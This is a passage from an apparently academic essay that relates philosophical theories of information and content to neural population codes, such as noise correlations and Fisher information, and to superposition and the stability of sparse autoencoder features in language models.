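Neither Dretske nor Shea could base information on ignorance. Dretske thought that information exists whether or not anyone receives it, and he hoped to eliminate any dependence on what the receiver knows. On Shea's account, the French direction helps the model predict text regardless of what the researcher knows about that direction.

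The last candidate is the randomness of the initial weights. When Nikolaou and colleagues say that a collision has probability zero, they mean that almost no initial weights would lead to a network with one. This differs from the probability that a prompt is French given an activation of one particular network. Saxe and colleagues accuse Tishby's side of confusing the two. They argue that even if random training makes the weights vary as much as possible between runs, the activations in any one network need not leave us as uncertain as possible about its input.

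Dretske would treat the weights as channel conditions, like the wiring of a doorbell, and hold them fixed. Otherwise an activation would carry almost no information about the prompt, because the same list of numbers could come from a French prompt in one network and a German prompt in another. Scarantino could allow the weights to vary, since someone might find a file of activations without knowing which model produced them. Shea could use different training runs as evidence about function. If models with different starting weights kept developing a direction for French, this would suggest that such a direction helps them predict text.

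## What neural population codes show about noisy, distributed signals

A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same thing, so anyone reading its activity is left uncertain about what the animal saw. No single neuron matters much. Brains rely on population codes, in which many neurons, each noisy or broadly tuned, jointly represent a quantity. Neuroscientists have had to work out how much anyone could learn from such signals.

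A standard example is area MT, a part of the monkey's visual cortex whose neurons respond to movement. Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2000) describe a neuron's firing rate r, in spikes per second, as the sum of two terms:

r = f(s) + n

Here s is the direction of movement, f(s) is the neuron's average response to that direction, and n is noise, which changes from one presentation to the next. The function f is the neuron's tuning curve, which is typically bell-shaped and peaks at the neuron's preferred direction. A neuron that averages 20 spikes per second for some direction might fire at 18 on one presentation and 22 on another.

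If a neuron fires at 54 spikes per second, its tuning curve might have contributed 50 and noise 4, or the tuning curve 30 and noise 24. The first is more probable because small amounts of noise are more common than large ones, but we can't be certain from a single response. The rate would be ambiguous even without noise, because a bell-shaped tuning curve reaches each height below its peak twice. For example, a neuron that prefers 90° responds equally, on average, to 60° and 120°.

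Neuroscientists usually model the noise with a normal distribution. As with Gaussian noise in an artificial network, this means that on Dretske's account no firing rate carries strict information about the direction.

### Reading a population

Suppose an experimenter records 64 of these neurons, with preferred directions spread evenly around the circle. If she plots each neuron's response against its preferred direction, she gets a ragged hill centred near the true direction. Pouget and colleagues describe several ways to estimate the direction from this hill.

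The simplest method for estimating a direction from firing rates is the population vector. Each neuron contributes an arrow that points in its preferred direction, with a length equal to its firing rate, and the estimate is the direction of the arrows' sum. If neurons that prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° fire at 30, 30, 10 and 10 spikes per second, the opposing arrows partly cancel and the sum points to 45°. This method needs only the neurons' preferred directions and firing rates, but it can be less accurate than methods that use more information about the neurons.

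Maximum likelihood uses the whole tuning curves and the statistics of the noise. It picks the direction that would have made the observed responses most probable. If the noise is normal, independent and equally large in every neuron, this is the direction s that minimises

Σ (rᵢ − fᵢ(s))²

In effect, the method slides a smooth hill along the ragged one until it finds the best fit.

A Bayesian decoder gives a probability for every direction instead of a single estimate:

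P(s | r) = P(r | s) × P(s) / P(r)

P(s) is how probable each direction was beforehand. If the experimenter shows movement only at 0° and 180°, the decoder correctly gives every other direction a probability of zero. The same activity therefore supports different conclusions in different experiments, as the "on" reading did when the researcher changed her mix of prompts.

A brain has no table of tuning curves, but it may be able to approximate maximum likelihood estimation without one. Pouget and colleagues describe a simulated network in which neurons excite or inhibit their neighbours, turning a noisy hill of activity into a smooth one. With suitable connections, the peak of the smooth hill is at or very near the maximum likelihood estimate.

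Fisher information measures how precise any such estimate could be. For one neuron whose noise has a constant standard deviation σ, it is

I(s) = (f′(s) / σ)²

where f′(s) is the slope of the tuning curve. An estimate that is right on average cannot have a variance below 1/I. If the rate changes by 0.9 spikes per second for each degree, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the estimate's standard deviation is at least 5 / 0.9, or about 5.6°.

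The slope of the tuning curve is zero at its peak, and so is the Fisher information. The most active neurons therefore carry the least information about a small change of direction, and those on the flanks of their curves carry the most. This matters for theories that assign a signal the content it correlates with best. Under Usher's rule, for example, strong firing would presumably represent the neuron's preferred direction, since that direction makes strong firing most probable. But the neurons that best explain a monkey's success at distinguishing 60° from 62° are tuned to other directions.

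Fisher information also concerns only small changes in the stimulus. The neuron that prefers 90° may be good at distinguishing 60° from 62° but unable to distinguish 60° from 120°.

### Noise that neurons share

In real brains, neurons' fluctuations are correlated. If their noise were independent, each neuron's Fisher information would add to the total, and a large enough population could reach any level of precision.

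Suppose N neurons all respond more strongly to stimulus A than to stimulus B, by the same average amount Δ. Each has noise with variance v, and any two have a noise correlation of c. A reader adds up all the responses. The difference between the two average totals is NΔ. The variance of the total is Nv from the neurons separately plus N(N − 1)cv from the pairs. Dividing the squared difference by the variance gives the squared discriminability:

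d² = (Δ² / v) × N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

The first factor is the value for a single neuron, and the second is how many times better the population does:

| Neurons | c = 0 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 |
| Limit | none | 100 | 10 |

If each neuron has a squared discriminability of 1, correlated noise limits the squared discriminability of the whole population to 1/c, where c is the noise correlation between neurons. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, call 0.1 a typical correlation for neurons in the cortex and retina. If the noise is normal, a reader using one neuron will confuse two stimuli 31 percent of the time. With 100 neurons and a correlation of 0.1, the error rate falls to 6.5 percent, and no number of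 neurons can bring it below 5.7 percent. With independent noise, 100 neurons would produce about one error in 3.5 million.

The effects of correlations between neurons are easy to miss in small recordings. In *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, Averbeck, Latham and Pouget consider a model whose strongest correlations are 0.1. These correlations change the information by less than 1 percent for two neurons, but reduce it by a factor of almost 25 for a few thousand.

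But correlated noise does not always impose a limit. Suppose half of the neurons respond more to A and half respond more to B, while every pair still has a correlation of 0.1. A reader can subtract one half's total from the other's, which cancels the noise shared by all the neurons and adds up their signals. The second factor becomes N / (1 − c), so 100 neurons do 111 times better than one, compared with 100 times better if the noise were independent.

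Moreno-Bote and colleagues identified the noise that no reader can cancel in *Information-limiting correlations* (2014). When the stimulus changes slightly, the average activity of the population shifts in a certain direction, given by the list of all the neurons' slopes. Noise imposes a limit only if part of it lies along that same direction, so that it changes the activity just as a change in the stimulus would. They call the resulting correlations differential correlations. If ε is the variance of this part of the noise, and I₀ is the Fisher information that the population would have without it, then

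I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

As the population grows, I₀ can increase without limit, but I cannot exceed 1/ε. If the noise mimics random shifts in the stimulus with a standard deviation of 2°, then ε is 4, and no estimate that is right on average can have a standard deviation below 2°, however many neurons the reader uses. The shared noise in the first example was of this kind, because a change from B to A also raises every neuron's response.

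Cortical neurons probably inherit some noise like this. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out that they receive their input, including its noise, from a smaller population. If random activity in the eye resembles the effect of tilting a bar by one degree, the cortex will respond as if the bar had tilted. Averbeck and colleagues conclude that information in the brain must level off eventually, since later stages cannot contain more information about a stimulus than the senses supplied. How many neurons it takes to reach that limit is still an open question.

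The limit applies to Fisher information, but Shannon's mutual information can behave differently. In the two-neuron model in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024), stronger differential correlations always reduced Fisher information but increasingly benefited mutual information. The neurons' average responses follow a curve as the stimulus changes, and Fisher information does not account for the curve's bend.

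### Counting neurons in mice

Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, tested for a limit on sensory information. They showed mice striped patterns drifting in eight directions and recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex. Each added neuron contributed less information than the last. They then shuffled the presentations separately for each neuron, which removes the correlations between neurons but leaves each neuron's own responses unchanged. With the shuffled data, information grew in proportion to the number of neurons.

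They then compared a model of unlimited growth with one in which the information approaches a limit L:

1/I = 1/(aN) + 1/L

Here a is the information each neuron would add if there were no limit. The second model fitted better in almost every comparison, and it implied that tens of thousands of neurons, out of the hundreds of thousands in this part of the mouse's cortex, carry 95 percent of the limit, L. This is a long extrapolation, because every recording included fewer than 400 neurons and, according to the formula, reaching 95 percent of L takes 19 times as many neurons as reaching half of it.

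Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reached the opposite conclusion. They reanalysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons from each of five mice that had watched stripes oriented between 43° and 47°. They separated the noise into independent patterns of activity, then measured each pattern's strength and how closely it lined up with the effect of a change in orientation. The strongest patterns lined up with that effect, but not closely enough to limit information. In one mouse, they estimated that information grows roughly as N to the power 0.52, where N is the number of neurons, so four times as many neurons carry about twice as much information.

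Moosavi and colleagues also object that a curve with a limit can fit a finite recording very well even if the information has no limit. This is a good objection to Kafashan and colleagues' extrapolation, but Moosavi and colleagues also extrapolate, from power laws fitted to the recorded neurons. They accept that the eye supplies a limited amount of information but leave this out of their theory. The disagreement is therefore about whether noise in the cortex stops information from growing with the number of neurons before it reaches the limit set by the eye. Moosavi and colleagues also strengthen part of the earlier theory. Moreno-Bote and colleagues had proved only for certain patterns of noise that differential correlations alone can limit information. Moosavi and colleagues prove it for any sample drawn from a fixed population, if the information keeps rising towards a limit as the sample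 grows.

Both studies found that the information is spread over many neurons, with a lot of redundancy. Kafashan and colleagues could recover 90 percent of a recording's information about one pair of directions from the best 30 percent of its neurons, but the same neurons provided only about 55 percent of the information about a neighbouring pair.

About a third of the recorded neurons had no appreciable tuning, yet such neurons can still be useful. Suppose neuron 1 responds to the stimulus and neuron 2 does not, but their noise has a correlation of 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 times neuron 2's response from neuron 1's removes much of the noise and none of the signal. The squared discriminability rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.8²), or 2.8. Neuron 2's response alone does not change the probability of the stimulus, so it carries no correlational information about it. It changes that probability only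 in combination with neuron 1's response. Under a theory that assigns content to neurons one at a time, neuron 1 represents the stimulus and neuron 2 does not, which leaves out most of what makes the pair informative.

### Activity that stands for a distribution

Scarantino and Skyrms describe the content of a signal partly or wholly with a list of numbers, one for each state of the world. Some neuroscientists think populations of neurons encode lists of this kind. Zemel, Dayan and Pouget (1998) proposed that the joint activity of a population could encode a probability distribution over a quantity rather than a single value. Such a scheme is called a probabilistic population code.

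A simple case shows how this could work. Suppose the neurons fire independently, the variance of each neuron's spike count equals its average, and the tuning curves are bell-shaped with the same width σ. Suppose also that the preferred directions sᵢ are spaced so evenly that the expected total number of spikes is the same for every direction. If all directions were equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a normal distribution over directions with

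mean = Σ rᵢsᵢ / Σ rᵢ and variance = σ² / Σ rᵢ

where rᵢ is now the number of spikes from neuron i. If σ is 20°, then 100 spikes give a standard deviation of 2°, and 25 spikes give 4°. The position of the hill of activity therefore gives the best estimate, and its height gives the degree of certainty. If two populations with the same tuning curves carry independent evidence, perhaps one from sight and one from hearing, a third can combine the evidence correctly by adding their spikes, neuron by neuron. The more certain population automatically gets more weight.

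Experiments on transparent motion suggest that the brain sometimes needs to read more than a single value from a population of neurons. Transparent motion is what people see through the windscreen of a moving car, where the glass looks still and the scenery behind it moves. Pouget and colleagues discuss experiments in which monkeys watched two sets of dots drift across each other. Each neuron's response was roughly the average of its responses to each set alone. When the two directions were less than about 30° apart, the population's activity formed a single hill, only slightly broader than usual, and a maximum likelihood decoder would report one direction halfway between them. Yet monkeys and people can still see two directions when they are little more than 10° apart, so the brain apparently uses the breadth of the hill.

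A broad hill of neural activity is ambiguous because it could represent two movements or one movement of uncertain direction. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the total amount of activity might distinguish the two cases, though they do not know how the brain would control that total.

Being able to calculate a distribution from these codes does not show that their content is graded. Anyone who knows the tuning curves, the noise and the prior probabilities can calculate one from any noisy signal, including a faulty thermometer's reading, but that does not make the thermometer's content a distribution. Shea mentions that neuroscientists need a theory of content to settle their dispute over whether brains encode single values or distributions. On his theory, the width of the distribution should be part of the content only if it helps explain the animal's success, for instance because the animal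 relies less on its eyes at dusk. If later stages use only the peak of the hill, a single direction is enough to explain that success.

Error also works differently for distributions. If the activity gives leftward movement a probability of 0.7, a single rightward movement doesn't make that probability wrong. It would be wrong if leftward movement occurred on, say, only half of such occasions.

### From decodable to represented

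Neuroscientists often train a decoder on recorded activity and conclude from its success that the activity represents what the decoder recovered. In 2019, the philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein argued that decodability is a poor guide to what neural activity represents. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, cite them for the point that artefacts in the data can often explain a decoder's success.

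Even when the data are sound, decoding a face from activity in a brain area doesn't show that the area recognises faces. Everything you recognise by sight reaches your brain through your eyes, and later processing cannot add information about what is in front of you. So if a decoder can identify a face from activity in your visual cortex, a powerful enough decoder could identify it from activity in your retina, yet we don't conclude that the retina recognises faces.

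The recordings that Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed provide another example. The researchers who made them estimated that decoders could distinguish orientations only about 0.34° apart. This is nearly 100 times finer than mice manage in behavioural tests, and the researchers concluded that later stages of processing, not noise in the visual cortex, limit what mice perceive. The activity seems to carry distinctions that the mice do not use, at least in those tests. Scarantino would say that it carries the information anyway. Shea would presumably deny that it represents these distinctions, unless they contribute to the animal's success in some other way.

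Defenders of decoding can reply that decoders should be limited. Many neuroscientists allow only linear decoders, which take a weighted sum of the neurons' responses, because a neuron in the next area could do roughly the same. This restriction handles the case of the retina, since a weighted sum of retinal responses is unlikely to identify a face under different lighting and from different angles. But Ivanova and colleagues point out that the branches of real neurons also perform nonlinear operations, so a linear decoder may underestimate what the next area could extract. Even a perfectly chosen decoder would show only that the next area could extract the information, not that it actually does so.

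Another reply is that decoding is evidence, though not proof, that the animal uses the decoded information. If activity in some area tracks direction closely, it would be surprising if the animal made no use of it. But much of the correlation in a brain results from the input alone, as it does in the retina, so close tracking is only modest evidence of use.

Defenders have a stronger case when they connect the decoder to behaviour. If a monkey tends to make errors on the same trials as the decoder, and responds slowly when the decoder's output is close to its decision boundary, the monkey is more likely to be relying on something like what the decoder measures. Experimenters can also stimulate or suppress the neurons and see whether the monkey's choices change. This evidence is strong, but using it concedes much of the critics' case, because the conclusion no longer rests on decodability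 alone. Ivanova and colleagues report broad agreement in neuroscience and machine learning that decodability alone is often not enough.

### Irrelevant features as noise

Researchers can read every unit in an artificial network exactly, so they don't need to extrapolate from a few hundred neurons to hundreds of thousands. The same prompt always produces the same activation. A theory of noisy populations might therefore seem not to apply to artificial networks.

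Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke call a response noisy if it varies between presentations of the same stimulus, even if the causes are entirely deterministic. Some of the variation may come from other stimuli or from unrelated brain activity. A researcher can define noise similarly for the French direction by holding fixed whether the prompt is French and letting everything else vary, including its topic, length and tone. The readings then vary from one French prompt to the next, much as a neuron's firing rate varies between presentations.

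The same mathematics then applies. If Δ is now the difference between the average activations for French and for other prompts, and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group (assumed to be the same for both), the best linear reader achieves

d² = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ

Researchers often find a direction by subtracting one average activation from another, which gives Δ but ignores Σ. Suppose one unit responds to French and to formal language, a second responds only to formal language, and their correlation is 0.8, as for the two neurons above. The difference between the averages involves only the first unit. The best direction also subtracts 0.8 times the second unit's activation, which makes it 2.8 times better by this measure. A researcher who looked only for units that respond to French would discard the second unit.

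Adding units does not help if an irrelevant feature moves the activation along Δ. An English menu full of French dish names might shift the activation much as a French text would. No weighted sum of the units could then distinguish a small shift caused by the menu from the same shift caused by French, just as pooling neurons cannot average out differential correlations.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because the network's limit applies only to readers that compute a weighted sum. When noise in the eye mimics a tilted bar, no reader can recover the true angle from anything in the cortex. But the menu almost certainly has a different activation from every French prompt, so a more flexible reader could tell them apart.

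The amount of noise, like mutual information, depends on the choice of prompts, and testing only formal recipes would remove much of the noise. Laboratory neuroscience has a similar problem, because experimenters usually measure noise by repeating one controlled stimulus, while an animal in the wild has to judge direction as the lighting and contrast change. When Kafashan and colleagues raised the contrast of their patterns from 10 to 25 percent, the tuning curves of most neurons changed in height. For anyone trying to read only the direction from these neurons, this variation is as much a nuisance as random firing.

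## Whether superposed features are carried determinately

The English menu with French dish names is a case of interference, which is hard to avoid if a network packs many properties into one activation. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property that a network tracks. Many researchers assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that each feature has its own direction and that an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

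An n-dimensional space can contain at most n directions at right angles to one another. A network that stores more than n features in that space therefore has to let some of their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Because of this overlap, an activation may not carry definite information about each feature.

### Why sparse features can share space

The smallest case is two features in a single number. Feature A adds 1 to the number and feature B subtracts 1. A positive number means A, a negative number means B, and zero means neither or both. If each feature is active independently 1 percent of the time, both are active in only 1 case in 10,000. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, compare this with using the number for A alone and ignoring B. The total expected squared error is 0.0002 if the features share the number and 0.01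 if they don't. Sharing gives a lower error whenever each feature is active less than half the time.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. Its small networks squeeze a list of feature strengths x into a shorter list h, and then try to restore it:

h = Wx
x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂, giving more weight to more important features. When features were often active, the trained network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. As features became sparser, networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, arranging their directions as opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons. Some networks could also compute with features stored this way. The paper suggests that ordinary networks are "in some sense noisily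 simulating larger, highly sparse networks". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a model can learn to overlap features that rarely occur together, so they seldom interfere.

In a large model, each overlap can be small. If an activation of 4,096 numbers stores ten times that many features, a standard bound implies that the largest overlap between two directions is at least 0.015, compared with 0.5 for three directions in a plane. But small overlaps add up when many features are active. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a linear reader, which takes only weighted sums, can handle exponentially many features, but that the number of dimensions must grow roughly with the square of the number of features active at once. For a nonlinear reader, the number of dimensions only has to grow in proportion to the number of active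 features.

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) studied on-off features and a reader like the one in the toy models. For suitable feature directions, the reader identifies exactly which features are active in almost all cases, even when the number active is not far below the number of dimensions. For the reader to succeed in every case, the number active can be only about the square root of the number of dimensions, or 64 for 4,096 dimensions. Both results leave out constant factors. Success in almost all cases is enough on a graded view of information, but Dretske's theory requires success in every case that he counts as relevant.

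### Three features in a plane

Suppose an activation of two numbers stores three on-off features, A, B and C. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. Each feature is active independently with a probability of 0.01, and the activation is the sum of the active features' directions:

| Active features | Probability | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.970299 | (0, 0) |
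| A | 0.009801 | (1, 0) |
| B | 0.009801 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | 0.009801 | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| A and B | 0.000099 | (0.5, 0.87) |
| A and C | 0.000099 | (0.5, −0.87) |
| B and C | 0.000099 | (−1, 0) |
| A, B and C | 0.000001 | (0, 0) |

The eight combinations of active and inactive features produce only seven distinct activations, because the three feature directions add up to zero. Six of these activations determine which features are active. The seventh, (0, 0), occurs when either none or all three are active, and given that activation, the probability that none is active is about 0.999999.

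A ticket in Dretske's lottery has the same chance of losing, so the rarity of the alternative is not enough for him to say that (0, 0) carries the information that A is inactive. He would need some other reason to call that alternative irrelevant.

A's direction lies along the first neuron, so the reading along it is the first number. Only A raises this number, and B and C both lower it, so a positive reading carries the strict information that A is active. On the graded view, it carries 6.64 bits in favour of A. A reading of zero or less does not guarantee that A is inactive, because the reading is also zero when all three features are active. But it reduces the probability that A is active to about one in a million, which is 13.27 bits against A.

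The reading along A's direction is also informative about B. A negative reading raises the probability of B from 0.01 to 0.50, because only B or C could have caused it. So on the graded view, what engineers call interference is information about other features.

### Neurons, readings and whole activations

How well the activation carries a feature depends on how much of the activation we use. In a million inputs, B is active about 10,000 times. In 9,999 of these cases, the whole activation makes it certain that B is active, and so does a positive reading along B's direction. The exception is the case in which all three features are active. The second neuron is positive only when B is active and C is not, so it makes B's activity certain in only 9,900 cases.

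The first neuron carries the information that B is active in only 99 cases, when B and C are active without A. Usually when B is active, the neuron's value is −0.5, which leaves B and C equally likely, so it carries only the information that B or C is active.

Researchers call neurons that respond to several features polysemantic. Ivanitskiy's team mention a famous human neuron that responded to pictures of both Jennifer Aniston and her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow. But polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. As Shi and colleagues explain, two features can have directions at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, although the directions don't overlap and no information is lost. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) likewise treats the code as a property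 of the network and not of single neurons.

Other arrangements also produce false alarms. If five directions are evenly spaced around the plane, each has an overlap of 0.31 with its neighbours, so one active feature produces a positive reading along two other directions. A threshold above 0.31 would prevent these false alarms as long as only one feature is active. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active, the reading along its direction is 0.62.

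Some of the French direction's 45 false alarms could have this cause, but its overlap with other directions may not be an accident of how the model stores features. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models use overlapping directions to encode relations between features. If the French and Spanish directions overlap because the languages have much in common, a raised French reading on a Spanish prompt may reflect a real similarity.

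### When features vary in strength

Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three directions to store amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 1. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) both produce the activation (1/3, 0). The salmon is the dark red with 2/3 of every colour added, and adding the same amount of all three never changes the activation because the directions add up to zero. If at most two of the three colours can be present, each activation comes from only one set of amounts, but then salmon and white cannot occur.

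If a, b and c are the strengths of the three features, the reading along A's direction is

a − (b + c)/2

A positive reading still guarantees that A is active. But the reading can now be zero or less when A and just one other feature are active. For example, if A has strength 0.2 and B has strength 1, the reading is −0.3. If an active feature is equally likely to have any strength from 0 to 1, the chance that A is active despite a reading of zero or less is about 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in a million for on-off features.

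The two versions of Dretske's definition also give different results when strengths vary. The activation (1/3, 0) could come from red alone, or from all three colours if green and blue are exactly equal. If strengths are continuous, exact equality has a probability of zero, so the probability that only red is present is 1. But no law prevents green and blue from being equal. The activation therefore carries the information that green is absent if the definition requires only a probability of 1, but not if it requires a law.

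### Overlap and the whole prompt

These collisions are compatible with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost never produce the same activation. In a language model, the prompt determines the features, so an activation that fixes the prompt also fixes every feature the network computes from the prompt, however much the features' directions overlap. A prompt with all three features and a prompt with none might produce the same readings along those three directions, but the rest of their activations would almost certainly differ.

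Even in the plane, the collision between on-off features depends on angles of exactly 120°. Turning C's direction by one degree towards B's moves "all three" 0.017 away from "none". The eight combinations then land on eight different points, so the whole activation determines every feature. Randomly initialised weights are practically certain to break the exact arrangement. If strengths could vary freely, collisions would remain, because a weighted sum cannot reduce three independent numbers to two without losing information. But a language model accepts only finitely many prompts, so its features can take only finitely many combinations of strengths.

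Overlap is therefore a problem only for a reader with limits, since someone who knew the weights and had unlimited time could work out the prompt and then all its features. A test that checks only whether A's reading is positive would still miss A when all three features are active, because the reading after the one-degree turn is −0.015.

How much of a feature can be recovered also depends on which operations the reader is allowed. When two features share one number, the best weighted sum accounts for only half of the variation in each, however rare they are. A reader that can also set negative numbers to zero accounts for 99 percent if each feature is active 1 percent of the time. So the activations may still carry a feature that a linear probe recovers badly.

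### Different seeds, different features

So far we have assumed that we know what the features are. Someone who has only the activations must also work out the features' directions, and more than one set of directions may fit the data.

Suppose that up to two of the three colours can be present, and that we turn all three directions by 10 degrees. Every point in the plane still lies on or between two of the new directions, so every activation is still exactly a sum of at most two of them. But a pure red, which needed one direction before, now needs two.

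Sparse autoencoders, like those that Deng and colleagues used to find French directions, are trained to find economical descriptions of this kind. Each autoencoder learns a set of directions, called its dictionary. In the common TopK version, only the k strongest directions are active at a time. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a network has a definite set of features and autoencoders find them, the seed should not affect which features they find. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would produce approximately the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of its directions.

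In practice, the directions an autoencoder learns depend a good deal on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They counted two directions as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, an angle of up to 46°. This is stricter than it sounds, because random directions in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90° apart. For the language model Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of about 131,000 directions, two runs shared only 30 percent of their directions. For the much smaller Pythia 160M and about 33,000 directions, they shared 42 percent. Even with nine runs, about 35 percent of a run's directions appeared in no other run.

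Some of the directions that appeared in only one run were not noise. For example, one run had a direction for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its counterpart in the other run responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features that the model truly uses.

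In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 directions, of which 64 were active at a time. About 52 percent of the directions reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. More training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8 percent. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises large strengths instead of fixing the number of active directions, had almost no unstable directions but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

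The number of active directions can greatly affect how stable directions are across runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did three sparse autoencoder training runs at each of three settings on a very small language model. With 64 directions active, 64 percent of a run's directions had matches in both other runs. With 128 active, 56 percent did, and with 256 active, only 3 percent did. Many directions at the 256 setting were rarely active, but even among the rest, only about 16 percent were stable.

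A direction that reappears when a dictionary is retrained with a different seed may still not be a basic feature. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which Patrick Leask and others trained two dictionaries on GPT-2 with different seeds, and 94 percent of the directions in one had a match in the other. But when Leask's team trained another autoencoder on the directions of a larger dictionary, it partly rebuilt each one from about four other directions, accounting for 55 percent of their variation. Many of the directions therefore seemed to be combinations of simpler ones.

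An autoencoder's success at its own task also does not show that it has found the right features. Shi and colleagues report a test on artificial data with only two underlying features, in which a random dictionary of 1,000 directions achieved a better combination of accuracy and sparsity than the best dictionary of two. They also describe an autoencoder for the model Gemma-2-2B with a direction for words that begin with S. This direction stayed inactive on "short" because a direction for that particular word had taken over its role. Someone who relied on the general direction would miss the initial S of "short", although the activation carried it.

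### The case for stable features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that activations may have basic features. Their theorem assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K feature directions from a larger dictionary, that no 2K of these directions come close to cancelling out, and that every combination of K features occurs with enough variety in their strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same size describes the activations with K or fewer features each, and any smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many features for some inputs.

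The three colours satisfy the cancellation condition only if K is 1. With one colour at a time, the activations lie along three rays, so plotting enough of them would reveal the directions. With two at a time, the directions rotated by 10 degrees do equally well by the theorem's standard, which is the largest number of features any input needs, not the average.

The theorem does not show that real activations meet its conditions, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence that real activations don't. They respond by testing predictions. If basic features exist, small dictionaries should recover the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should keep them and add rarer ones. They trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 percent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had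 a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. The overlap was at most 15 percent for a standard method that looks for the directions of greatest variation.

Peng and colleagues also explain some apparent instability in the directions that dictionaries find. One direction in a small dictionary responded to both mathematical transformations and the *Transformers* films, while a larger dictionary had separate directions for the two. They theorize that small dictionaries merge features to save space, and that the merged directions disappear as dictionaries grow.

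Other evidence suggests that the stable directions reflect something in the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable directions disappeared. Automatically generated descriptions of the remaining directions could still score well, so a plausible label is much weaker evidence than stability. Lim and colleagues found that matched directions from different runs activated on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

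Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions from different runs lay in much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space, although the individual directions differed. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but the directions they found within the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. So for some features there may be a fact about which plane or larger region carries them, but no fact that an autoencoder can find about which directions within it are the features.

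### Which dictionary is the network's own?

Suppose one autoencoder describes an activation with a single direction for French cookery, and another uses separate directions for French and for food. On the strict view, these descriptions don't conflict, because an activation that uniquely identifies the prompt carries all of these facts about it, whichever directions an autoencoder finds. Dretske's definition therefore settles what information the activation carries, but not how to divide that information into features.

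The graded view does not provide one either. On that view, we can measure how many bits each direction carries about French and so identify the best sign of French. But the best sign of French in a dictionary might be a direction that helps the autoencoder meet its training objective but that the network never uses.

Use-based theories are more helpful here because they tie content to what the later layers rely on. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable directions from the activations, GPT-2's predictions became much worse. Removing unstable directions did comparatively little harm, even though they removed four times as many because unstable directions are active less often. This is evidence that the model relies more on what the stable directions carry. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on those particular directions, because removing any important part of an activation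 would damage the model's predictions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested more directly whether models treat certain directions as special. They note that earlier evidence for superposition in language models was indirect, mainly the success of sparse autoencoders. A network that computes with overlapping features has to suppress interference while still responding to the features. It should therefore respond more to a push along one feature's direction than to an equal push along a mixture of two.

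They pushed activations in an early layer and measured the effect near the end of the model. If v₁ and v₂ are the parts of a push along two directions, scaled by the model's sensitivity to each, they assumed that the effect depends on

|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ

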